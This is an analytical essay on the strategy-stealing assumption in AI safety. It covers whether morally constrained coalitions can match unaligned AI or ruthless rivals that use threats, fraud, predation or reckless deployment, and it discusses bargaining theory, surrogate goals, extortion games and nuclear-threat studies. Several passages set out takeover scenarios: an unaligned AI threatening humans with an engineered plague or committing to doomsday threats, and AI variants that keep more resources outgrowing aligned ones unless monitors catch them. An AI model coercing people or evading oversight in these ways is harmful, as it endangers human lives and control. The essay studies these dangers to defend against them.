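# Destructive and coercive strategies that morally constrained coalitions decline to copy

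## What is the strategy-stealing argument, and which strategies does it leave out?

Some groups seek power by threatening mass killing, running frauds, preying on people whom nobody protects, or rushing out technologies that help attackers more than defenders. A morally constrained coalition is a group of actors that rules out some effective strategies because of the harm they do or the rules they break. Whether such a coalition loses ground to rivals with fewer limits is an old question in war, politics and business. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophes, have made this question more exact because they want to know whether AI systems that serve human interests could hold their own against systems that do not. They often start from the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly the assumption that a well-meaning group can do whatever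 a ruthless competitor of the same size can do to gain influence, and can decide afterwards how to use it.

The name comes from combinatorial game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player cannot have a guaranteed win in many symmetric two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The argument shows only that one side cannot have an advantage to itself if the other can copy it, not which moves to play. The version about AI borrows this idea but little of the mathematics.

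### Flexible influence

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of humans, controls 1 percent of all resources and humans control the other 99. He asks whether humans can expect at least 99 percent of the universe's resources to end up serving purposes they like. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's faction, and every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and together they hold 99 percent. The argument works only if each group can keep pace, so Christiano assumes that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, an equally large group of humans has a corresponding plan that yields about as much flexible influence.

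Influence is "flexible" if its holder can decide later how to use it. Money is an example. An AI working for humans can run the same business as an AI that wants paperclips (the stock example of a pointless goal), with the profits going to the humans instead. Flexibility matters because humans, unlike a paperclip maximizer, do not yet know what they want in the long run. If they had to agree on that before competing, they would start late.

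Copying other people's investments can substitute for knowing which investment is best. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Jessica Taylor imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and that people disagree about which. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light, and others buy panels that absorb blue. An AI investing for a user with no opinion can match the market. If 60 percent of all panels are green-absorbing, it puts 60 percent of the user's budget into those and 40 percent into blue. The user then keeps the same share of the world's energy production whichever color the sun turns, though someone with a well-founded view about the sun could do better.

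Some ways of gaining influence cannot be copied in this way. Christiano mentions a parliament with obscure rules, where a maneuver may help one set of values but not another. A majority can also copy a minority's strategy of favoring partners who share its values, but a minority has too few such partners to copy the majority. The assumption therefore applies to fairly large groups and is most plausible when a majority copies a minority.

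### Taylor's theorem

The 99-groups argument rests on a theorem that Taylor proved in 2017 about what she calls a unit-sum game. Each of *n* players chooses an action and then receives a share of a prize. Some unknown fact about the world (such as the color of the sun) may also affect the shares. No share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, so the players cannot make the prize larger or smaller. The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares, so that it makes no difference which player is which. A coalition is a set of players with a joint policy, which may be random, for choosing its members' actions.

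Theorem 2 covers a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number. For any policy the other players follow, the coalition has a policy that earns it an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

The proof treats everyone outside the coalition as one rival with *m* players. The rival has at most *n*/*k* players, so the coalition is large enough to form *k* − 1 groups of *m* players each. Any remaining members can do anything. Each group picks its actions at random from the same probability distribution as the rival, independently of the other groups. The rival and the groups are then *k* teams of equal size with the same policy, so by symmetry each has the same expected share *s*. The remaining members' share cannot be negative, so *k* times *s* is at most 1. The rival's expected share is therefore at most 1/*k*,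 and the coalition gets the rest.

Take *k* = 100, with 1,000 players of whom 10 are rivals. The coalition's 990 members form 99 groups of ten, and each group copies the rival team's plan. One hundred identical teams then divide the prize, so each expects 1 percent and the coalition expects 99 percent. Even a clever plan that might have won 30 percent against other strategies expects only 1 percent against 99 copies of itself. The coalition doesn't need more internal unity than its rival, since only the ten members of each group have to act together.

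The theorem guarantees a coalition at most a proportional share of the prize, and sometimes less. Suppose five players each start with a fifth of the prize and choose red or blue. Everyone on the more popular color must hand over their fifth, to be split among those on the less popular one. One of two allies chooses red and the other blue. The other three players do best by dividing two against one, which leaves them with half the prize although they are 60 percent of the players. If all three choose the same color, they get nothing. For a coalition of three in five, the theorem applies only with *k* = 2, so it guarantees just half. At 99 to 1 the groups divide evenly, and this shortfall disappears.

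A more practical difficulty is that choosing a strategy "given the policy of everybody else" requires the coalition to know roughly what its rival is doing. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this knowledge can matter in symmetric games with a constant total and more than two players, such as poker or mahjong. The paper proves that a player who wants only an equal share cannot secure it in the worst case unless all the opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the player to model them. In its simplest example, three players each choose 0 or 1. A player in the majority gains a half, the odd one out loses 1, and nobody gains or loses if all three choose the same number. If both opponents always choose 1, the third player breaks even only by also choosing 1, but a player who trained without watching them may well have settled on 0. Taylor's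 majority is in a much stronger position than a lone player facing several opponents, but a rival that hides its strategy or keeps changing it can still gain on the majority while the majority has nothing to copy.

### What each destructive strategy breaks

Taylor's proof assumes that an action yields the same share whoever takes it, that the total stays fixed, and that the coalition can take any action its rival takes.

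Christiano gives a reason to accept the fixed total for the very long run, though it may look like the least realistic of these assumptions. What anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can yet influence. Present decisions might speed up or delay the settlement of space by decades, but astronomical events unfold over millions of millennia, so the delay matters little. People can still change who gets which part. He makes an exception for extinction. Taylor makes nearly the same exception, saying that humans' share of power on Earth should carry over into space unless someone damages the world so badly, for instance by causing a severe nuclear winter, that nobody ever leaves it.

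Threats of mass harm fall under that exception. Someone who can credibly threaten to destroy the world can reduce the total from 1 to 0, which is impossible in a unit-sum game. Even if they never do, the threat changes the bargaining, because the other side now compares a small share with nothing.

Reckless deployment is the early release of a technology that favors attackers or could cause a catastrophe by accident. It also violates the assumption of a fixed total, because it puts that total at risk, and copying it increases the risk. For example, a rival with 1 percent of the resources might take a gamble that has a 1 percent chance of ruining everything for everyone. If the coalition's 99 groups each take the same gamble, and the risks are independent, the world survives with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The coalition still has 99 percent of whatever is left,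 as Taylor's proof requires, but the expected value of its share has fallen by almost two thirds.

Fraud is different because, to a first approximation, it doesn't change the total. The swindler gains what the victim loses, though the fraud also damages trust. A member of the coalition could tell the same lie and collect the same money, but the coalition has ruled out fraud, so it doesn't copy the swindler's actions. To copy them as the theorem requires, the 99 groups would have to cheat everyone they could, including each other. Fraud also works only while it stays hidden, so the coalition may not know for some time that there is a strategy to copy.

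Predation on unprotected people breaks the symmetry. In a game that is symmetric in Taylor's sense, no action can single out a particular player, because swapping two players would then change who gets hurt. But predators choose victims who have no police, patron or army to protect them. If the victims belong to the coalition, a coalition group that robs them only moves wealth within the coalition, whereas an outsider who robs them keeps the whole gain. If the victims belong to no coalition and hold no power, they are not players in the game, and their suffering is left out unless a coalition that cares about them includes it in its own payoffs.

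### Cannot, will not, does not pay

These failures have different causes, which affect what a coalition can do about them. Sometimes the coalition cannot copy a rival's strategy. It can threaten to kill everyone unless it receives a larger share, but a rival who knows that the coalition wants people to live will not believe the threat. Dropping every moral rule would not help, because the coalition would still want people to live. This is the main reason it cannot answer a threat of mass harm with one of its own. Christiano points out a related weakness: humans have bodies, so an AI that cares only about paperclips might threaten them with an engineered plague. He adds that machines could also be the vulnerable side, since they depend on complicated infrastructure.

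The coalition could profit from fraud because people would believe the lie, but it refuses to copy the strategy because it has a rule against it. It forgoes whatever the fraud would have earned after the costs of exposure, an amount that could in principle be measured. Under enough pressure, the coalition could reverse this choice, whereas it could not simply choose to make a threat work when nobody believes it.

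Coalitions decline to copy reckless deployment mostly for a third reason, which is that copying it would leave them worse off. Suppose the earlier gamble, with its 1 percent chance of ruin, is so productive that a rival who takes it alone grows from 1 percent of all influence to 10. A coalition that holds back keeps 90 percent of a world that survives with probability 0.99, so it expects about 0.89 of the original prize. If all its groups take the gamble too, it expects about 0.36. Holding back is much the better choice, even though the coalition loses some of its relative position. A coalition that followed no moral rules and only weighed expected outcomes would also refuse the gamble, provided that it wanted something from the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

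Predation falls under two of these headings. Most coalitions that would refuse to enslave or rob defenseless people have a rule against it, and a coalition without such a rule would still count the victims' losses against the takings if it cared about the victims. The difference matters when the stakes rise, because a coalition with a rule may refuse however much it could take, while one that only weighs losses against gains might go ahead once the takings are large enough and the victims few. Threats can also fall under two headings, since a coalition that somehow made its threat to kill millions believable might have a rule against making it. Disbelief is still the first obstacle to that strategy, because a coalition gives up nothing by ruling out a threat that would not work anyway.

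### Waste and disadvantage

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, explained in a 2025 talk why the parties could solve only part of the problem by agreeing to stop. Some competition leaves everyone worse off than an available alternative. In an arms race, each side builds a large arsenal because the other does, though both would prefer to have small arsenals and keep the money. A credible agreement would therefore benefit every party, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier to reach.

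Other competition favors bad values even when nothing is wasted. One side gains because it is willing to lie or steal, or because the most effective strategy involves suffering that only its opponent minds. That side likes the result, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. Carlsmith worries most about values that favor growth and consumption for their own sake, which he calls locust-like. He proposes preventing such competitors from arising or growing strong, and he discusses at length how dangerous that much control over others could be.

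Suppose a small group threatens mass destruction and the majority gives in. The outcome is efficient, since the threat is never carried out and no further deal would make both sides better off, but the small group holds far more than its share. The computer engineer Wei Dai has built a small game with the same feature, in which the more cautious player surrenders before anyone takes a risk. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives the general reason. Bargaining secures each party only what it would have if the talks failed, and a stronger party may be able to push that below what the weaker one had before they met. A peaceful agreement can then leave the weaker party worse off than it would be without the other side.

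Carlsmith also concedes that anyone who wants to refute the assumption can pick, from all conceivable values, the ones best suited to beating a decent opponent. Actual rivals are a narrower set, since they may have taboos of their own or dependents to protect, and most would also lose something in a catastrophe. A theorem therefore can't establish whether a given strategy puts a constrained coalition at a disadvantage, because that depends on who uses it.

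### How good is the approximation?

Most of Christiano's post describes eleven ways his assumption could fail. He considers AI alignment the most important: if people can build smart AI but can't make it pursue their goals, then building it is a strategy open only to those whose goals happen to match the AI's. The last is that people care about things other than long-run influence. If unaligned AI has 1 percent of the resources and invests all of it in the future, while humans invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence (Christiano rounds to 10). People may also care how they acquire resources, and "an agent without such scruples could potentially pull ahead". He thinks strong preferences of this kind probably break the assumption unless the majority can agree to suppress the unscrupulous.

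He still expects the effect to be small, because he thinks most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he says he is unsure. He has no strong view on bargaining under threat and could imagine it being a serious problem. Overall, he concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that one can act as if it held and study the exceptions. That conclusion depends on the size of the effects, and the post contains almost no estimates of size. In particular, he does not estimate how much a competitor gains by lacking scruples or how long the gain lasts.

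In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai called the word "assumption" misleading, since people seemed to treat copying as a goal to work towards and not as a premise they had reason to believe. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for use in other arguments, and that he would welcome a separate name for the goal. Dai also objected to the claim that an AI which cares more about the future gets only a one-time advantage. He argued that even a single gain could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value. Human users may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and an AI that defers to their short-term wishes would fail in the same way.

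The size of the threat depends on whether the rival's gain is really "one-time". A rival that jumps from 1 percent to 9 and stays there is a minor problem for a coalition that holds the other 91. A rival that starts at 1 percent and grows 10 percent faster than the coalition every year holds more than half of everything after about 48 years. Mohseni models this kind of compounding in a population of AI variants, where the aligned ones give up resources for the sake of humans and so keep less for themselves. If variants that keep more also spread faster, the aligned ones last only while someone reliably imposes losses on the others, whether monitors catch them, developers retire them or customers leave. That supports Christiano's proviso about suppressing the unscrupulous, but it also implies that the suppression must continue, because the pressure returns whenever enforcement lapses. The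 result relies heavily on the premise that keeping more means spreading faster, which might not hold if few people are willing to run a variant known for taking whatever it can.

Two definitions make such claims testable. A rival has a *lasting advantage* if it gains relative power and the gain survives exposure, retaliation and the other side's adaptation. A swindler who triples a fortune but loses it all at trial has no lasting advantage, and neither does an army whose terror draws a stronger enemy into the war. A coalition has *parity* if its share of influence stays in proportion to the resources it started with. In Christiano's example, parity means keeping 99 percent of influence, so a fall to 91 percent is a failure of parity even though the coalition still dominates.

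Both definitions concern shares, so parity can stay intact while everyone gets poorer, as when a disaster destroys half of what a reckless rival and a cautious coalition each have. In the gamble above, by contrast, the coalition does best by accepting a smaller share of a world that is more likely to survive.

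## Can a small group win more than its share by threatening mass harm?

In a case from Christiano's post, agents with 1 percent of all resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split with everyone else. The majority keeps 50 of every 100 points of influence if it gives in, and 99 if it refuses and the threat was empty. If the small group would carry out the threat after a refusal with probability *p*, refusing is worth 99(1 − *p*) points on average. A majority that considers only its average share should therefore concede once *p* passes 49/99, or a little over 49 percent.

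A smaller demand can succeed with a much less credible threat. At a *p* of 10 percent, refusing leaves the majority with 89.1 points on average, so it would give up as much as 9.9 points to remove the risk. That is almost ten times what the small group owns, even though the threat is 90 percent likely to be a bluff. If the same threat can come back after each payment, and the majority each time pays the most that removing the risk is worth to it, it holds about 47 points after the seventh payment, although no payment was a mistake when considered alone.

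These calculations take *p* as given, even though carrying out the threat would kill the group along with everyone else. After a refusal, the group would do better to back down and keep its 1 point. The threat therefore works only as a credible commitment, one that others expect the group to honor even against its own interest. The group might build a device that goes off automatically after a refusal, or hand the decision to an AI that nobody can persuade to back down. If it binds itself to certain destruction after a refusal, it risks only 1 point for a chance at 50, so it gains on average whenever the chance of a concession is above 2 percent.

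### Why the majority cannot answer in kind

A majority that held 99 of 100 points and threatened to destroy the world unless it got the last one would be risking 99 points to gain 1. It would need to be more than 99 percent sure of success for the threat to be worth making. So even a majority indifferent to human life would have no reason to make this threat, and a rival who did the same calculation would not believe it.

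The majority also cannot copy the threat group by group, as in Taylor's proof. Suppose each of its 99 groups also threatens to end the world unless it gets half. Together with the original threat, the 100 demands add up to fifty times the prize. At most two groups can get half, and any of the others can then destroy everything.

Destroying the whole world would badly hurt whoever did it, but an AI might lose little by destroying only what humans need. People depend on breathable air, crops, a tolerable climate and freedom from plague. An AI that needs none of these could take them away and still keep its 1 point, so the majority would have more reason to believe its threat. If the AI expected to take over what the dead left behind, it would not even need to bargain. Christiano observes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure. This gives people some protection for as long as the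 AI relies on them to run things like power stations, because it would suffer from their deaths.

People can also be coerced by threats to what they care about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a case in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives them up, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. The wider a coalition's concerns, the more targets someone like Alice has, and she may have nothing comparable for the coalition to threaten.

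Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. They don't estimate how likely this is, and they say they have not studied the problem closely. Little public work on it exists, partly because researchers fear that discussing threats makes them more common. A count of wars or atrocities would miss such losses, because successful extortion leaves no destruction.

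The essay expresses hope about trade between people with different values, and predicts that advanced AI will make contracts that nobody can break. The same technology would presumably let people who make threats commit to carrying them out. The essay also expresses doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

### A policy of never conceding

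A threat gains the small group nothing if the majority refuses to concede. The threat is worth making only if the chance of a concession is above 2 percent, so the majority can remove the incentive by convincing the group that the chance is lower. The majority can refuse without lying or threatening anyone, so refusal is an obvious policy for a morally constrained coalition.

Refusing all threats fails against rivals who have already committed to carrying theirs out. A group may have built its device before it heard of the policy, or may wrongly believe that the majority will give in. Let *c* be the chance that the rival is of this kind and will certainly carry out its threat. If the majority always refuses, other rivals make no threat, so it keeps 99 points with probability 1 − *c* and loses everything with probability *c*. If everyone knows that it concedes, every rival makes the threat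 and the majority ends up with 50. Refusing is therefore better as long as *c* is below about 49 percent.

The policy of refusing is hard to keep once a threat arrives. With *c* at 10 percent, the policy was worth 89.1 points in advance, but the majority now knows that it faces the one kind of rival the policy could not deter. Conceding would save 50 points that refusing would lose. If the majority would reconsider at this point, rivals can foresee that, and the policy deters nobody.

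So the majority has to bind itself too, and accept a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Counting that chance as a loss of only 9.9 points favors the policy, because many people would consider extinction far worse than a proportional loss of influence. A coalition that shares this view will want to concede at a lower *p*, and its rivals may know that. Threats of retaliation add little deterrence against a group that has arranged to destroy itself.

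If AI agents do the bargaining, how they respond to threats matters too. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) reports that, in preliminary tests, some language models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat might be a rival's promise to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the user suspends a campaign. The researchers had to write prompts that discouraged both habits before they could run their main experiments. These models were from around 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but an agent that gives in to pointless threats would let anyone extract concessions with almost no effort.

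### Races to commit first

A policy of refusal deters only those who have not yet committed, so each side races to commit before the other does, in what is called a commitment race. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out, leaving successors that together demand 120 percent.

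Two AIs can both lock in even if neither is foolish. Suppose that if both lock in, the resource is destroyed; if only one does, the other sees this and settles for 40 percent, leaving it 60; and if neither does, they split the resource evenly. If *x* is the chance that the other AI locks in, an AI can expect 60(1 − *x*) percent of the resource from locking in and 50 − 10*x* percent from holding back. Locking in gives the larger expected share whenever *x* is below 20 percent. If each AI thinks the other's chance of locking in is below that threshold, both will lock in and lose everything.

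DiGiovanni explains why an AI may not want to commit to dropping its demand for 60 percent if it verifies that the other AI has made an incompatible commitment. This exception might prevent a clash, but the AI might reason that if the other side sees it will back down, the other side will make a high demand on purpose. It may then prefer to commit without the exception.

Complete transparency does not remove the problem either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit programs that can read each other's code before acting. In its Scheduling Game, two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 points to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0. Each person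 suspects that the other's program will push for its owner's favorite slot but yield to a program that never budges. Given that belief, each does best by submitting a program that never budges, so both do, and the meeting does not take place.

A race to commit first probably disadvantages a morally constrained coalition, even when neither side wants a catastrophe. The coalition's many groups want to consult one another and look for mistakes, so they will take longer to commit than a single AI with a fixed aim. They could hurry, but a hasty commitment to refuse demands is dangerous for the same reason as a hasty threat.

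### Making conflict cheaper

Some researchers try to reduce the damage when bargaining fails, without changing what each side demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. The parties could instruct their negotiators to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This would avoid the deaths without changing either side's prospects.

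Surrogate goals apply this idea to threats. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare by making his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to get Bob out of the market. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

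A surrogate goal can also be applied to the 99-to-1 threat. Suppose the small group always carries out its threat after a refusal, and the majority's AI gives in half the time. The majority gets 50 points when its AI gives in and nothing when it refuses, for an average of 25. Now suppose the AI treats a threat by the group to burn its own 1 percent exactly as it treats a threat to destroy the world. It still gives in half the time, but the majority keeps its 99 points after a refusal, so its average rises to 74.5. The surrogate goal nearly triples the majority's expected points, but the small group, with 1 percent of the resources, still expects 25 percent of the influence.

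DiGiovanni sees it as an advantage that such arrangements preserve bargaining power. Conflict could become more likely if they made one side demand more, and a side that demanded less because of them would be easier to exploit. But because they preserve bargaining power, they do not restore parity. A threatener accepts a surrogate goal because it keeps its leverage, and it would have no reason to cooperate with a proposal that took that leverage away.

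The main theorem about renegotiation has the same limitation. In the Scheduling Game, the two programs could agree in advance that any clash sends them both to slot 3, where each person gets 1 point instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player is always willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no alternative is better for everybody. In the Scheduling Game this floor is 1 point, which is also what a player gets by giving in completely. If the efficient outcomes in Christiano's case range from a 99 to 1 split to an even split, the majority's floor is 50 points. That is much better than a destroyed world, but the majority could also get 50 points by surrendering.

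Building agents with surrogate goals looks feasible. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and checked whether language models gave in to both at the same rate. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the task should be easier for newer models.

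The experiments measured only how the target responded, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal. If Alice doubts that the agent really cares about burned money, or has never heard of surrogate goals, she will keep threatening what Bob values.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists several conditions that researchers have not settled:

- **Timing.** The existing proofs assume that the parties commit independently of one another. A party that broadcasts its commitment early in order to influence the others changes the incentives, and surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment.
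- **Verification.** Each party has to check how the other would have behaved without the arrangement. Otherwise it may suspect that the other side is bargaining harder because conflict has become less costly.
- **Beliefs.** A party must not expect those who reject the arrangement to bargain more aggressively against those who accept it.
- **Choosing an arrangement.** The parties may insist on different improvements, in which case they are bargaining all over again.

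The worry about harder bargaining applies most directly to parity. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands 50 percent of the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree to keep these demands but fight without the device if they clash. This would improve on the original plans, but the first AI may be worse off for agreeing if the second would have demanded less without this protection. One aim of the agenda is therefore to find rules under which the availability of such an improvement does not raise anyone's demands. The agenda leaves open which rule is right.

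AI developers could also rule out these arrangements by accident. A company might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed the humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that situation. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he isn't confident enough to conclude that developers needn't act.

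### Extortion in repeated games

Extortion on a smaller scale usually happens more than once, and the victim has other people to deal with. Game theorists have studied it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

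*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that one player can control how the two players divide whatever they earn above the 1 point each gets from mutual defection. If she wants three times as much of this surplus as her opponent, she cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which both cooperated. If only she cooperated, the probability is 1/2, and if only he did, it is 7/26. After mutual defection she always defects. Over many rounds her surplus is three times his, whatever he does and however much he remembers. His best response is to cooperate every time, which earns him 1.91 points a round and her 3.73. If both always cooperated, each would earn 3.

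There is a limit to how much she can demand, because a larger ratio brings his best score closer to 1, and at 1 he has no reason to cooperate. If he realizes that she might change her strategy, he can also refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, which lowers both their scores. But if she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", resisting only hurts him. A policy of never conceding has the same weakness against a threatener who is already committed.

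Extortion does much worse in a large population whose members copy whoever is doing well. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) uses a version in which a player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. An extortioner takes twice her partner's surplus, while a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. When the two meet, the extortioner averages 0.84 points a round and her opponent 0.42. But two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 points each per round, and two extortioners earn nothing. When only these two strategies compete, the extortioner is at a disadvantage once the population has more than three members.

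Players who cooperate unconditionally do not protect a population in this way. With the same numbers, they can coexist indefinitely with extortioners, who settle at a fifth of the population. But strategies can resist extortion without being harsh. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) describes generous strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly. A generous player never scores more than her opponent in a match, yet in all but the smallest populations, generous strategies can replace extortionate ones, and some of them resist replacement by any other strategy. In the paper's simulations of evolution among strategies that remember one round, populations spent over a hundred times longer near the generous strategies that were hardest to replace than chance would predict.

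Very small populations are an exception, because a player can get ahead there by doing better than the few others, even if everyone does badly. Extortion can also last between separate populations, such as rulers and subjects, or host organisms and the symbionts living inside them, because extortioners then never meet each other. But the extortioners must adapt much more slowly than their victims. If they adapt quickly, they give in to the temptation to stop cooperating altogether, and lose the cooperation they depended on. In simulations for *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, the slower side took more than 90 percent of the surplus on average.

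People playing for money resist extortion, at least at first. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous players did, because people withheld cooperation even though it cost them money. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports the opposite ranking when the games were long enough and participants knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortioners then averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid. This may be because people see little point in punishing a program that cannot take offense or change its strategy. If so, an AI known to be inflexible could extort more from people than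 a human could.

The population results depend on conditions that a threat to destroy the world does not meet. In these games, the worst an extortioner can do to an opponent who keeps refusing is hold them to the payoff of mutual defection. The other players can still benefit from cooperating with each other, and a refusal that goes badly sets a player back only a few rounds. That is a fair model of a firm that pressures its suppliers, and a large coalition whose members can trade with each other should be able to outlast such a rival. A group that can end the world doesn't need anyone's cooperation. It can harm all 99 of the majority's groups at once, and one failed refusal ends the game for everyone. The majority then faces it as a single opponent in a single match, where extortion does best.

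## What have threats and violence against civilians gained those who used them?

Nobody has yet threatened to destroy the world unless given a larger share of it, so the evidence comes from lesser threats and violence by states with nuclear weapons, armies that starved or shelled civilians, and groups that bombed them. Whether these cases point to a lasting advantage depends partly on what the coercer wanted. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone act or give something up, while deterrence is a threat meant to stop them from acting. If a rival with 1 percent of all resources can only deter, it will keep its 1 percent and the majority will lose nothing. The rival can increase its share through threats only if it can compel.

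### Nuclear threats

States with nuclear weapons do not seem to get their way more often than other states when they make demands. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) calls the weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". Sechser and Fuhrmann later extended the argument in a book, which the Arms Control Association reviewed in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. According to the review, their data contain 210 compellent threats by one state against another. Nuclear-armed states made 50 of these and succeeded with 10, or 20 percent, compared with 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. Six more successes would have brought the nuclear states level with the others, so the figures are better evidence that nuclear weapons add little to a threat than that they make it less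 likely to succeed.

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons for this result. A state that used nuclear weapons to take something would face an enormous international backlash. It seldom has much at stake in the dispute, and it usually has conventional forces that could take the same thing.

Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same journal issue, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Across 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises, the side with the larger arsenal tended to win. In a later version of the analysis, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, that side was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals. Kroenig treats a crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. The side that would suffer less in a war can bear more of that risk.

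The two studies measured different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and looked only at demands for change. Kroenig studied only states with nuclear weapons and asked who won each crisis, and a state can win by keeping disputed territory it already holds. His crisis data do not separate threats to take from threats to keep, as Sechser pointed out in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, which describes his own dataset. Some of Kroenig's winners may only have deterred an attack, so both studies could be right.

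Kroenig's result is also fragile. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalyzed his data and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack seemed to matter more than its relative size. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

Most disputes in either dataset never turned nuclear. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, therefore looked for cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon if refused. They found only ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases, two of which barely qualify. They judge three of the ten to be plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China during their 1969 border conflict, and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which they think both sides got part of what they wanted.

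Only the threat to Japan brought a large and lasting gain, and Japan was already losing the war. The Soviet threat got China to negotiate, which Sechser and Fuhrmann call a "feeble" victory. In Cuba, the United States wanted the Soviet Union to remove missiles it had just installed, so the American aim could be described as either preserving the status quo or changing it. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Kyle Beardsley uses this crisis to question how researchers decide which state to label the challenger.

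Downes and Glaser do not think arsenals usually predict who will win. A state that sees a nuclear threat coming can leave the dispute early, and those that stay tend to care a great deal about the outcome or to have strong forces of their own. The two sides are therefore well matched by the time anyone makes the threat. But a surprise threat gives the target no chance to leave. The target has to account for the other side's arsenal all at once, as Japan did, and a very unequal nuclear balance should then favor the side making the threat.

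### Threats that never enter the data

If some targets give way before they are threatened, the success rate of the remaining threats can be badly misleading. Suppose a nuclear power has 100 disputes. In 60 of them its neighbor gives way at once, fearing what might follow. The nuclear power never issues a threat in these cases, so no dataset includes them. In the other 40 the neighbor resists, and the nuclear power makes a threat each time and succeeds in 8. A weaker state also has 100 disputes. It gets its way without a threat in 10, makes threats in the other 90 and succeeds in 29 of those. The recorded success rates are 20 and 32 percent, as in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, even though the nuclear power got its way in 68 disputes and the weaker state in only 39.

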